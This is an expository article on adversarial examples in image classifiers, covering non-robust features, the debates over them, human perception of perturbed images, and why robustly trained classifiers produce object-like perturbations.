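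The fixed-label result is more informative. Each training image was given the label of the next class in the CIFAR-10 list, so birds with static added were labelled "cat" and cats with static added were labelled "deer". A classifier that learned from beaks and whiskers would label the test set's birds as cats and its cats as deer, and would score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the static much of what distinguishes the classes.

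Ilyas and colleagues also tested the same classifier on a test set with labels shifted by the same rule. It matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the static than on the visible objects. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier instead, a new classifier trained on the resulting images matched the true labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. Small perturbations rarely change an adversarially trained classifier's answer, so these contained little information about the target class, and the new classifier learned from the visible objects.

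In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph. They adjusted the pixels until the ordinary classifier's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to a particular training photograph, then gave the resulting picture that photograph's label. The pictures did not resemble the photographs, yet a new classifier trained on them labelled 45.6% of the real test photographs correctly. When they started from a different training photograph instead of noise, accuracy rose to 87.7%.

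These results suggest that a model can learn something meaningful even if its perturbations look meaningless. The static may well not correspond to any concept that people use, but it can still contain patterns that distinguish real cats from real deer, and those patterns are part of what the classifier learned.

### Did visible features leak into the static?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the experiment, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) considered whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this could happen when the labels are random. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature's average for that label is zero. If the perturbation shifts the feature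 by 0.1 towards each picture's new label, the average becomes 0.1. A classifier could learn the correct rule from that small difference, even though the feature is robust.

To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear model on the random-label pictures using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. It labelled 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly. He calls this a weak lower bound, since more complex features might leak more. He compares it with a total accuracy of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leaked share may be larger than his comparison suggests.

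The same test on the fixed-label pictures gave 6.8%, which is below chance. The visible features in those pictures point strongly to the wrong label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-label set partly to rule out leakage, and Goh agrees that it gives the stronger evidence.

In another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh raised a problem with the definition. A robust feature, such as ear shape, can be added to a large multiple of a fragile pattern that never occurs in real photographs. On real photographs the combination equals ear shape and is useful, but a tiny perturbation can reverse it. It therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but point out that such features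 could not explain the fixed-label result, because the perturbation would change only the useless part and the new classifier would learn to associate the ears with the wrong class.

### Perturbations that carry nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations can also fool a classifier when they contain no learnable information about the target class. He trained one classifier to attack and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for changes to the picture that pushed the first classifier towards the target class while the other ten still classified it correctly. The resulting perturbations relied only on peculiarities of the classifier under attack, rather than on anything it shared with the others.

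Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the perturbations fooled the model they targeted 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for standard perturbations. But they produced the target label in a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard ones. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds. The table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues, all for new classifiers tested on CIFAR-10.

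| Source | Perturbation in the training pictures | Matches true label | Matches shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Standard, L2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran | Standard, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | Specific to one classifier, L2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran | Standard, L∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | Specific to one classifier, L∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

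When the perturbations were specific to one classifier, the new classifiers learned the visible objects and almost nothing else. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the finding, but said they had claimed only that many adversarial inputs come from useful features, not all, and that fixing a model's bugs would therefore not remove its vulnerability. They also argued that new classifiers learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible ones. Nakkiran's results with a standard L∞ attack don't fit that pattern, with 40.4% for the visible objects and 23.7% for the non-robust features. How much a classifier learns from the perturbation rather than the visible object seems to depend on how the attacker made the perturbation.

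Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which overfitting alone made a classifier fragile. The pictures were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures, and after one pass through them it was still robust. Once it had memorised nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. These perturbations exploit only the fitting of wrong labels, so a viewer would be right to call them meaningless, even though the network had learned to tell black from white.

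In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They reproduced the relabelling result, then trained four more copies of each classifier they attacked. If a perturbation hardly changed the copies' average output, they called it a bug in the attacked classifier. If it changed that output about as much as swapping in a real photograph of the target class, they concluded that it had altered features all the copies used. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations at small budgets were bugs, while most of those at larger budgets altered shared features.

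Crawford and colleagues also found a simpler sign of the difference when they applied the flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts used in training to the altered pictures. Standard perturbations with a budget of 16/255 kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations built with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of those pictures went back to their original label. They think the two kinds of perturbation lie on a continuous spectrum.

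This matters for counterfactual explanations, which aim for the smallest change that alters the answer. For an ordinary classifier, such a change may be more likely than a larger one to exploit a quirk of that one model. However, the experiments used ResNets, and Crawford and colleagues warn that their measure may not work for architectures whose training runs differ widely. The results may therefore not hold for the vision transformers in many current systems. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea by training classifiers with an added penalty for changing their output under perturbations of up to 4/255, to measure how accuracy changes as they rely less on non-robust features.

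### Learning from another model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations were unnecessary. He trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 briefly, to about 63% accuracy, then used it to relabel all 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new classifier trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled photographs scored 49.7% on the real test set.

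In a more extreme version, Wallace used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new classifier trained on the clothing pictures with these labels then read 91% of real handwritten digits correctly. He concluded that the labels pass on information about the model that assigned them, which is known as distillation. On this view, the relabelling experiment was a special case of learning from a model's errors.

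Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new classifier learns the features the first model uses, which was their point. Suppose the first classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and mislabels a horse on grass as a frog. The new classifier can learn the same association, which is often correct on real photographs. It would have learned nothing useful if the first had relied on features with no predictive value. They also argued that distillation alone can't explain why Nakkiran's pictures, whose labels also match the first model's outputs, fail to teach a new classifier the true classes.

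Wallace's result shows that a model's labels can pass on information without a perturbation, so high accuracy after relabelling does not by itself show that the perturbation was the source. The evidence that the perturbation contains class information comes from the controls, which change only the perturbation and keep the photographs and labels the same.

### Features that help only one kind of training

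Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how general these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they argued that a truly useful feature should help under several methods of learning. They compared ordinary training on labels with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. These methods train a model to fill in hidden patches, remove added noise, or recognise altered copies of the same image. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each method had learned.

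Li and colleagues trained models on pictures made by matching a classifier's internal responses, as in the companion experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. For each method, they divided the accuracy on real test photographs by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.79 for robust features under all four methods, but as low as 0.31 for non-robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

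Adversarial perturbations also transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods. In one test, an attack designed for a self-supervised objective lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification objective lowered it to 0.8%. A simplified version of the first attack narrowed the gap, lowering accuracy to 33.2%.

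Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with wrong target labels, and their definition of a "real" feature is stricter than the one they criticise. A pattern can help one kind of classifier predict the labels of new photographs but be of little use to a model trained another way. Their results therefore do not refute the original finding, but they are evidence against treating the static as a general description of what a dog or a cat looks like.

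### One pattern for many images

Most adversarial perturbations are made for a single image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) presents patterns that each cause errors on many images. Such patterns are easy to find for a linear classifier because its gradient is the same for every input.

A deep network's gradient varies from one image to the next, so a universal pattern has to use directions that many images share. If the gradient is (2, −3, 1) for one image and (2, 3, −1) for another, only a change to the first pixel moves both scores in the same direction. Details that matter for just one image tend to cancel out. Some universal patterns show swirls or repeated textures when amplified.

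Ilyas and colleagues suggest that universal patterns are non-robust features. They also cite Jetley, Lord and Torr, who found patterns that mean nothing to people and can cause errors, but are also essential to a network's normal accuracy. To call a pattern meaningful, one would need evidence that it helps the classifier label ordinary photographs. A pattern that fools a classifier on many images shows a sensitivity that isn't limited to one photograph, but it might still be a bug that predicts nothing about real objects. Visible structure is not sufficient evidence either, since a swirl need not correspond to any concept the classifier uses.

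### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) searched for images that a network would assign to a familiar class with high confidence, although people could not recognise anything in them. They did not start from a photograph of a particular object. Some of the results look like television static and others like abstract designs. These images have no true label, so they are not adversarial inputs by Freiesleben's definition.

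*When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a review of research on adversarial examples, gives a geometric explanation. A classifier divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the part the training examples occupy, so confidence can be high far from any real example. The three-pixel classifier gives the picture (1, 0, 1) a score of 2.8, or a 94% probability of class A, compared with 57% for the original picture. The score measures how far a picture lies on A's side of the boundary, and a picture can lie far on that side without resembling any A in the training data.

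A fooling image shows that a particular pattern is enough to make a classifier output a label such as "lion". It also shows that high confidence is not evidence that a picture contains the labelled object, so anyone who relies on the classifier needs another way to detect inputs unlike its training data. It doesn't show which patterns the classifier uses to label photographs of lions, or how accurate it is on them.

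## Can people see what the classifier sees in an adversarial image?

Some perturbations contain patterns that distinguish real classes, so people might respond to those patterns too, even if they would describe them as noise. Researchers have tested this by showing people adversarial images and asking them to choose between labels. People agree with the classifier more often than chance, but how much more depends heavily on which images and labels the experimenter picks.

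### A glimpse of a photograph

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs of dogs, cats, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds and was then masked by a rapid series of random patterns. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", so guessing would be right half the time. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough for people to notice. The researchers optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, and gave every network an extra first layer that imitated how the eye's view blurs away from the centre of gaze.

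Any noise might make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so they also showed photographs with the perturbation turned upside down. The inverted perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the photograph. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later analysed the same experiment and estimated the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

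In another condition, neither button was correct. A viewer might see an aeroplane with a perturbation of up to 40 levels towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". If the perturbation only degraded the picture, the answers should split evenly. People chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally did not change which class a person saw when given unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues reran the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and unlimited viewing. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control, the same perturbation turned upside down. They concede that such large perturbations may work partly by hiding the areas people need to tell the animals apart. The control doesn't rule this out, because the upside-down perturbation covers different areas.

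### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, set no time limit. They told people that a machine had given each picture a name, sometimes a surprising one, and in most experiments asked them to guess that name. Many of the pictures were the fooling images made by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. They recruited 200 people for each experiment except the last, which had 400.

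Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which a participant agreed with the machine.

| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
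| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 2 labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 2 labels | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
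| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects with altered textures | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, someone guessing at random will match the machine once on average, so anyone with between two and 48 matches counts as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the images. But 10% agreement is almost five times the chance rate, so people were getting some information from the images.

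People could usually narrow the machine's label down to a few possibilities. Zhou and Firestone report that when participants guessed the label from 48 options, it was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images. Dujmović and colleagues point out that for 75% of the images, it was not the most popular answer. A few images looked like the thing named, such as one that the network labelled "chainlink fence", but for 21 of the 48 images, participants agreed with the network at or below chance level.

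The perturbed digits came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. In their own test, 349 people still named about 90% of the digits correctly when the distortion was below 14.29%. Zhou and Firestone used the same kind of digit but removed the original answer from the options. The two results are compatible, since a person can see a 4 and also judge that, among the other digits, it looks most like a 7.

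### Changing the images and the options

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out labels. They showed ten of the fooling images to 200 new participants, with four labels for each image. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 25%. When the alternatives shared some visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. One image was a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Those three labels were also among the network's thousand classes, yet it was more than 99% confident in "volcano".

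The choice of image mattered as much. Nguyen and colleagues made five fooling images for each of these classes, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the label. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the images chosen as most like the label and below chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

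They also generated their own static-like images by following the gradients of two networks. When they asked 200 people which of three such images matched a label, the answers were at chance, and no individual image was reliably above it. People had done better with the static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment, at 29.0% against a chance level of 12.5%. But that static came from an evolutionary search, and they noticed a small "object" near the middle of many of those images. People may therefore be able to read some kinds of static but not others.

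In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. When people chose between the networks' label and competing labels, they picked the networks' label less often than chance. This is partly a result of the design, because the researchers chose the competing labels guided by what an earlier group of 20 people had written down when asked what they saw in the images. Random alternatives make agreement look high. The agreement rate from either kind of test doesn't measure how similar human and machine vision are in general.

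### Faint changes with unlimited viewing

Most of the changes in these experiments were easy to see. Veerabadran and colleagues tested fainter ones, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, without a time limit. In three experiments, each with about 390 people, they showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so people couldn't choose between them based on the object. The intervals in the table cover all four sizes of change.

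| The two versions | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| A cat pushed towards "cat", and the same cat pushed away from it | 3 to 5 points | The perturbations might only sharpen or blur the cat |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | One version might look more distorted |
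| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same picture pushed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question is odd when the picture shows neither |

The cat-and-truck design gives the best evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters. Participants saw the same kind of pair whether they were asked which image was "more cat-like" or "more truck-like", and their choices changed with the question. A participant who simply preferred the cleaner picture would have given the same answer to both questions.

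The effect grew with the budget but was very small at the bottom of the range. With changes of 2 levels, people in this last design made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, as they would if the perturbation determined their choice on one trial in 25 and they guessed at random on the rest. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. Inattention pulls people's results towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor reason for the gap.

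When participants classified single images instead, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. So a perturbation can influence how people compare two pictures of an omelette without making either look like a cat.

These perturbations also had to work on six networks at once and survive rotation, shifting and rescaling. That probably excludes most quirks of individual networks, such as those Nakkiran's perturbations exploited, so the result may not apply to an attack on a single classifier. In another experiment, people preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly, to those made with convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's choices correlated weakly with the difference in edges (0.16), so people may be responding partly to faint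 contours.

### What a forced choice can establish

A forced-choice task requires an answer even from somebody who sees nothing relevant. Over thousands of trials, the answers can reveal a bias that no participant would notice or report. But because participants must answer, pressing "cat" is poor evidence that the person saw a cat.

Zhou and Firestone accept this limit and think it unlikely that their participants spontaneously recognised most of the images. They distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing, since a cloud can look like a dog without anybody taking it for one. They add that a classifier can't make this distinction either, because it must also pick from a fixed list. That is a reasonable defence of the classifier, but it makes its agreement with people less impressive, because both may only be choosing the least bad label.

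One remedy is to let people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with a button for each of ten classes and another marked "Cannot tell". Without the extra button, people who recognised 10% of the images and guessed at the rest would score 19%, and nobody could tell which of their correct answers were guesses.

A yes-or-no question has a different weakness, which is that people may agree with a label that also fits the unaltered photograph. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers saw adversarial photographs with the networks' new labels and agreed with 22.01% of those labels. The paper's explanation is that the labelled object is often easy to find in the picture, and a photograph of a busy scene can contain several objects. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the perturbation changed what people saw. Measuring that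 would require asking the same question about the unaltered photographs.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, conjecture that adversarial examples for humans do not exist, excluding images that are merely hard to recognise. The experiments above don't refute the conjecture, at least for people who can look as long as they like. Elsayed and colleagues got a substantial number of errors only with a very short exposure, and Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias in comparisons, which is much weaker than a confident mistake about what a photograph shows.

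### Images on which classifiers disagree

Newer studies have made images specifically to compare people with models. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the outputs of BigGAN, a generator of photograph-like images, for pictures on which two of four adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. They kept 1,008 pictures. Sixty people chose between the two disputed labels without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each picture.

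Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time (chance is 50%) on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' results are not as bad as they sound. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with the participant, so the average over all four has to be about 50%. The results do show that none of the four matched people notably better than the others.

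Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that had no role in making the images, and this comparison avoids the problem. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These classifiers therefore share a good deal with human judgement on difficult images, but clearly less than people share with one another. (Images made with such classifiers can also change what people see, which the next section takes up.)

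People don't always agree with each other, however. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes 20,000 digit-like images made to lie near networks' decision boundaries. The study recruited 400 people to label them as digits from 0 to 9, excluded 154 who failed checks, and used the remaining answers to assemble a set of images that people read differently. When people disagree about an image, the majority label is a weak basis for calling a network wrong.

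### What "imperceptible" means

Elsayed and colleagues stress that the definition of an adversarial perturbation does not require it to be imperceptible, although researchers often describe perturbations that way. Such a requirement would rule out adversarial examples for people, because a change that altered a person's classification would have to alter what the person perceived. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes that perturbations are imperceptible in practice, stating that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks.

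Some changes are invisible because the screen never shows them, as can happen with the panda perturbation. Zhou and Firestone argue that a person's failure to see the gibbon is then little evidence of how people recognise objects. They doubt that people could see it even if the screen showed the change, and suggest that the limits of the eye may explain this better than any difference in how people and networks classify objects.

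For larger changes, the answer depends on what viewers are asked to do. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and graded the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average grade was below 2 for budgets of 1 to 8 levels and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. But an average of 1.8, for example, could still mean that four in five people noticed the change. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka asked people whether an image had been altered. The participants almost always missed the smallest changes but detected those of 4 and 8 levels with some consistency.

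*SCOOTER* (2025), a protocol for testing attacks that have no fixed pixel budget, asks people to rate on a five-point scale whether an image has been modified. Participants may never see the original. This test suits a claim that people wouldn't notice the change when they see the modified image by itself, but someone who misses it might spot it at once if the two images were side by side. A brain-imaging study, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), instead set its threshold with a pilot test in which people had to discriminate between images.

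People may also be affected by a change they don't notice. Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed the faintest perturbations, and in experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, changes of 2 levels were enough to shift participants' choices slightly. The two studies used different images, so they don't prove that the same perturbation can go unnoticed and still shift choices, but they make it plausible.

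Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on the photograph. Elsayed and colleagues observed that a small change can be more noticeable in a dark region, so a perturbation with the same budget may be hidden in one picture and obvious in another. "Imperceptible" therefore describes a perturbation on a particular image, as a particular group of people saw it on a given display, for a given time and task. The budget alone can't establish that a perturbation is imperceptible, unless the change is too small for the display to show.

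## Why do changes look like objects when a classifier is trained to resist them?

The perturbations described so far mostly look like static. When researchers train a classifier to keep its answer under small perturbations, changing that answer requires larger alterations to the image. These often resemble parts of the new class, such as stripes on a horse being changed into a zebra. The resulting images are much easier to interpret, but they are weak evidence that the classifier is hard to fool, because some classifiers with object-like perturbations have turned out to be fragile.

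### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst perturbed version of each image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

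θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those with an L2 norm of at most ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization, as described in the first section, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

In practice, training alternates between the two. A program holds the weights fixed and perturbs each image in several small gradient steps that raise the loss, without exceeding the budget. It then holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original, correct labels. This takes longer than ordinary training and usually costs some accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network tested by Tsipras and colleagues labelled 92.20% of unaltered images correctly, but none under an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255. After adversarial training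 with that budget, the figures were 79.57% and 41.93%. (The second figure is called robust accuracy: the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.)

A linear classifier shows how this training removes the speckle. In the three-pixel example, the most damaging step lowered the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training takes this drop in score into account when computing the loss. Each unit of weight lowers the worst-case score by ε, so giving weight to a pixel reduces the loss only if the pixel's correlation with the label is roughly larger than ε. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely related to the digit, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose correlation was above a threshold. A linear classifier's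 gradient is its weights, so removing the small weights also removed the faint speckle from a picture of the gradient. The discarded pixels are a simple case of the non-robust features described earlier.

### Raising a target class in two classifiers

Suppose somebody wants two networks of the same design, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, to label a photograph of a dog "cat". For each network, a program changes the photograph in many small gradient steps that raise the "cat" score, as in the targeted attacks described earlier, and keeps the overall change within a set limit.

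The ordinary network's answer changes almost at once. Further steps make the network more confident, but the picture still looks like a dog covered in increasingly heavy grain. With the adversarially trained network, the first steps have little effect. As the picture changes further, it acquires shapes and textures that people associate with cats, and by the end many viewers would call it a cat. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named this property "perceptually aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

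Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradients of both kinds of network after only clipping and rescaling them. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the photograph. The researchers also searched for the altered image with the highest loss, with a large limit on how much the original could change. For ordinary networks the result looked like a noisy copy of the original, and for adversarially trained ones it often looked like a member of another class.

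The displayed images used far larger budgets than the training did:

| Dataset | L2 budget in training | L2 budget for the displayed images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 40 |

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 change of 40, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about 26 levels out of 255. A change of 1, the limit used in training, moves each by less than one level. The object-like changes are therefore much larger than those the network was trained to resist. Tsipras and colleagues note that changes this large can alter the true class of an image. If the dog photograph now shows a cat, the answer "cat" is correct, and by Freiesleben's definition the picture is no longer adversarial, though it can still be a counterfactual.

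### Pictures from a single classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same procedure to turn horses into zebras, fill in missing regions of photographs and produce new images. In one set of examples, they allowed an L2 change of 300. An all-black and an all-white photograph of the same size are 388 apart, so the search could repaint most of the picture. To produce a new image, they started with a random blur whose colours matched the typical layout of the class, then raised the class score. Some of the realism in the new images may therefore come from the starting blur.

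Santurkar and colleagues produced convincing ImageNet pictures using a classifier that labelled only 45% of images correctly, so convincing pictures don't show that a classifier is accurate. Their pictures did worse than those from the generator BigGAN on Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better), but did better on Inception Score, which is higher when another network classifies the pictures confidently (259.0 against 233.1). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the pictures did well on Inception Score because they are in effect adversarial inputs, which often work on other networks too. If so, a picture that looks like an object can still contain patterns that influence networks and that people overlook.

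In one of their failures, a classifier trained against L∞ perturbations to tell horses from zebras seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and pushing zebras towards "horse" did not give plausible horses. The failure is still useful to somebody inspecting the classifier, because a viewer can recognise sky and suspect a spurious feature. Adversarial training made the classifier's reliance on this feature visible but did not prevent it.

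Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, later used a robust classifier's gradients to steer an image generator.

### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, tested whether object-like changes still affect people when the changes are small. They perturbed pictures using ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and asked people what category each picture showed. Perturbations from ordinary networks left people's answers largely stable, but those from adversarially trained networks, within the same low range of sizes, strongly disrupted the answers and could steer them towards a category the researchers had chosen.

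This effect is much larger than the bias of a few percentage points that Veerabadran and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different images, perturbation budgets and tasks. So people's apparent immunity to small perturbations depends partly on which network made them. But if most viewers now see a new object in the picture, the old label may no longer be correct, so it is unclear whether these pictures count as adversarial inputs for humans.

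### The same effect without adversarial training

Object-like changes might have been a side effect of the min-max procedure. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by a different method. A smoothed classifier outputs an average:

smoothed f(x) = the average of f(x + noise)

The noise is random, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. A program can only estimate the average from a sample of noisy copies. But researchers can prove that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within some L2 distance of the image. Adversarial training gives no such proof for large networks, so researchers judge it by how well the networks resist the attacks they have tried.

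Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise (σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale). At each step, they averaged the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image. They compared this network with an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one, all with an L2 budget of 40. The ordinary network again produced grain, while images from both robust networks resembled the target class. With noise at σ = 0.25, the search tended to scatter features of the target across the picture, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object. Even the better pictures often lacked overall coherence, such as a "solar dish" made of several overlapping dishes.

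### An explanation in two dimensions

Adversarial training and smoothing both make a classifier less sensitive to changes in general, not specifically to changes that look unnatural. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation of why the remaining sensitivity should be to meaningful changes. Realistic images form a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all pixel arrays. A small change to a photograph has one part that runs along this surface, towards other realistic images, and one part that leaves it. They argue that robust training mainly removes a classifier's sensitivity to the part that leaves the surface.

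Two pixels are enough to show the idea. Suppose that both pixels are equally bright in every realistic picture, so that realistic pictures lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Bright pictures belong to the class "day" and dark ones to "night". Two classifiers compute the following scores, where a positive score means "day":

f(x) = 5x₁ − 3x₂ − 1

g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1

On the diagonal, where both pixels have the value t, both classifiers give a score of 2t − 1. They agree on every realistic picture, so you couldn't distinguish them with a test set of realistic pictures. Both score the picture (0.8, 0.8) at 0.6, but they behave very differently when somebody alters it.

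| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Smallest L2 change that reaches the border | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Picture at the border | (0.71, 0.85) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Picture after moving 0.85 towards "night" | (0.07, 1.00) | (0.20, 0.20) |
| Score of that picture | −3.6 | −0.6 |

The altered picture for g is plain and dark, like a real picture of night. The one for f has a black pixel beside a white pixel (after clipping at 1), which resembles static about as closely as two pixels can. No realistic picture of night scores below −1, so f also classifies the static as night with more confidence than it does any realistic picture of night.

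The gradient of f is the sum of a diagonal part, (1, 1), and a perpendicular part, (4, −4). The perpendicular part doesn't affect the score of any realistic picture, so training can remove it without losing accuracy. Removing it reduces the largest drop in score an attacker can cause under an L∞ budget of ε from 8ε to 2ε. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can push f from 0.6 to −0.2, but can push g only to 0.4. Shrinking the diagonal part would reduce sensitivity further, but it would also weaken the distinction between day and night, so a penalty on sensitivity conflicts with fitting the data only when it shrinks that part.

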